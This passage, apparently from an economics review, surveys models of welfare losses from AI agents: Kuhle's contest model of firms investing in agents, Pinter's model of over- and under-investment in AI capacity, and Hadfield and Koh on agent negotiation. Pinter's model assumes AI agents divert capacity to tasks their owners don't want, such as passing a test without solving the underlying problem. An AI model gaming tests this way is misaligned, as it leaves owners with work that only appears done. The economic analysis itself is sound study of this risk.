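| 3 | $42,200 | $39,100 |

Kuhle estimates that people with a risk aversion above about 2.5 would prefer the incomes of 1975, even though average income has since risen by 78 percent.

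It is less clear that technology caused the loss of welfare. Kuhle proves that when φ is above 1, raising c increases welfare only until c reaches the average skill divided by (φ − 1)σ². With IQ scores and a φ of 3, that level is 0.22, almost four times the 2024 value of c, so the rise in c alone would have improved welfare. The model shows a loss only because fitting it to the 2024 incomes also requires A to fall by more than 80 percent. The split between A and c also depends on where zero falls on the skill scale. If the average person scored 0 instead of 100, the same incomes would imply that A had risen and that any increase in c harmed a cautious person. We therefore can't tell from the income data how much of the rise in inequality came from technology.

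This kind of loss also differs from contest spending because it uses up no resources. Since average income rose so much, taxes and benefits could in principle have made everyone better off. In Kuhle's model, waste comes only from the part of pay that people earn by outcompeting others.

### Firms that invest in the skill of their agents

Kuhle suggests that the same model could describe firms investing in AI agents. If a firm's earnings rise exponentially with its agent's skill, each improvement is worth more than the last. The firm may then spend as much as it can borrow.

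Whether a firm stops spending on its own depends on how much skill the money buys. Suppose each doubling of spending adds the same amount of skill. In Kuhle's version of this case, expected earnings are proportional to spending raised to the power c. If c is 0.9, doubling spending raises expected earnings by 87 percent, so at some point another dollar is no longer worth spending. If c is above 1, doubling spending more than doubles expected earnings, and only lenders can stop the firm from spending more.

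Most firms can lose money even when c is below 1. With c = 0.9 and σ = 1, a firm that chooses the most profitable level of spending earns $1.11 on average for each dollar it spends. But a few very successful firms account for much of that average. The median firm gets back only 74 cents, and about 63 percent of firms lose money. These losses may hurt lenders but aren't necessarily bad for society, since the investments together still earn more than they cost. Unlike a person, who can't spread a career across many levels of skill, investors can also spread their money across many firms.

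Kuhle argues that if users flock to whichever chatbot is slightly better than the others, firms will earn some of their return at rivals' expense and will spend too much. He makes this argument by analogy, without a separate model or a test on data from AI companies.

### When more AI capacity can help

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, concludes that firms can install either too much AI capacity or too little. The model, from the Bank for International Settlements, has no prize. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it from useful work to a task their owners don't want, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The more capacity agents divert, the greater the risk of an accident that destroys part of the whole economy's output.

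In an economy with a single industry, firms install too much AI capacity. More capacity raises the demand for workers, and because the number of workers is fixed, wages rise. Useful work then becomes less profitable, so agents divert more of their capacity away from it and the risk of an accident rises. Each firm ignores these effects because it is too small to change wages or the overall risk. In Pinter's numerical example, welfare is highest when firms install about 14 percent less capacity than they would choose.

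With two industries, expanding one of them can raise welfare. Suppose people use software and devices together. If device makers install more AI capacity, they produce more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce. Its price rises, so software agents do more useful work with the capacity they already have. In the numerical example, agents divert 61 percent of capacity in the first industry and only 0.25 percent in the second. An extra unit of capacity in the second industry reduces total diversion by 0.02 units and raises welfare, while an extra unit in the first increases diversion by 0.63 units and lowers welfare.

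The result held in 25 of the 27 sets of assumptions Pinter tried about how strongly agents want to divert capacity. Diversion fell in only 14 of those 25. In the other 11, the useful work was worth more than the added risk. The result disappears if people can easily substitute one product for the other. A small tax on AI capacity in both industries raised welfare in all 27 cases, because the gain from shrinking the first industry was larger than the loss from shrinking the second. The result therefore doesn't mean that governments should subsidise AI in general.

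The effect on welfare changes sign because one firm's investment can either hurt or help other firms. In the upgrade game, a firm that buys a better agent cuts its rival's earnings from $25 to $6.25. In Pinter's two-industry example, device makers' investment makes useful work in software more valuable. More AI capacity is therefore more likely to help when it goes to firms whose products complement each other than when it goes to rivals for the same prize. The same chips can serve either purpose, so we can't tell from total spending on AI which effect is larger.

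### What economists have measured for AI agents

Nobody appears to have estimated how much AI agents' contest spending costs a whole economy. An estimate would require the share of income that agents compete for and the dissipation rate in those contests, and neither figure seems to exist. Estimates for single markets cover too little of the economy to take their place. For example, the race for speed in the world's stock markets is worth about $5 billion a year, less than 0.01 percent of world output.

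Other work on the whole economy studies different problems, such as how AI suppliers with market power could raise prices and harm displaced workers (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*). Pinter asked four language models to suggest values for the one-industry model. The language models' central answers imply that agents would divert between 1 and 7 percent of capacity, with a 0.1 to 1.3 percent chance of a serious common loss in a year. These figures rest on estimates for a hypothetical set of software firms, not measurements of real ones.

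Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn that there is too little evidence of how even current agents behave, and few tests of how they behave together. They also describe a loss that would not appear as contest spending. A principal can gain in a negotiation by using an agent that is less eager to agree, but if every principal chooses a stubborn agent, deals that would have benefited both sides may fail. Measuring that loss would require records of failed negotiations as well as of firms' spending on agents.

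Firms could provide some of the missing figures by reporting how much of their agents' computing time goes to bids, lawsuits and lobbying, and how much to making things. Economists could then check whether industries that use more agents for contests earn more in total, or only divide the same income differently.
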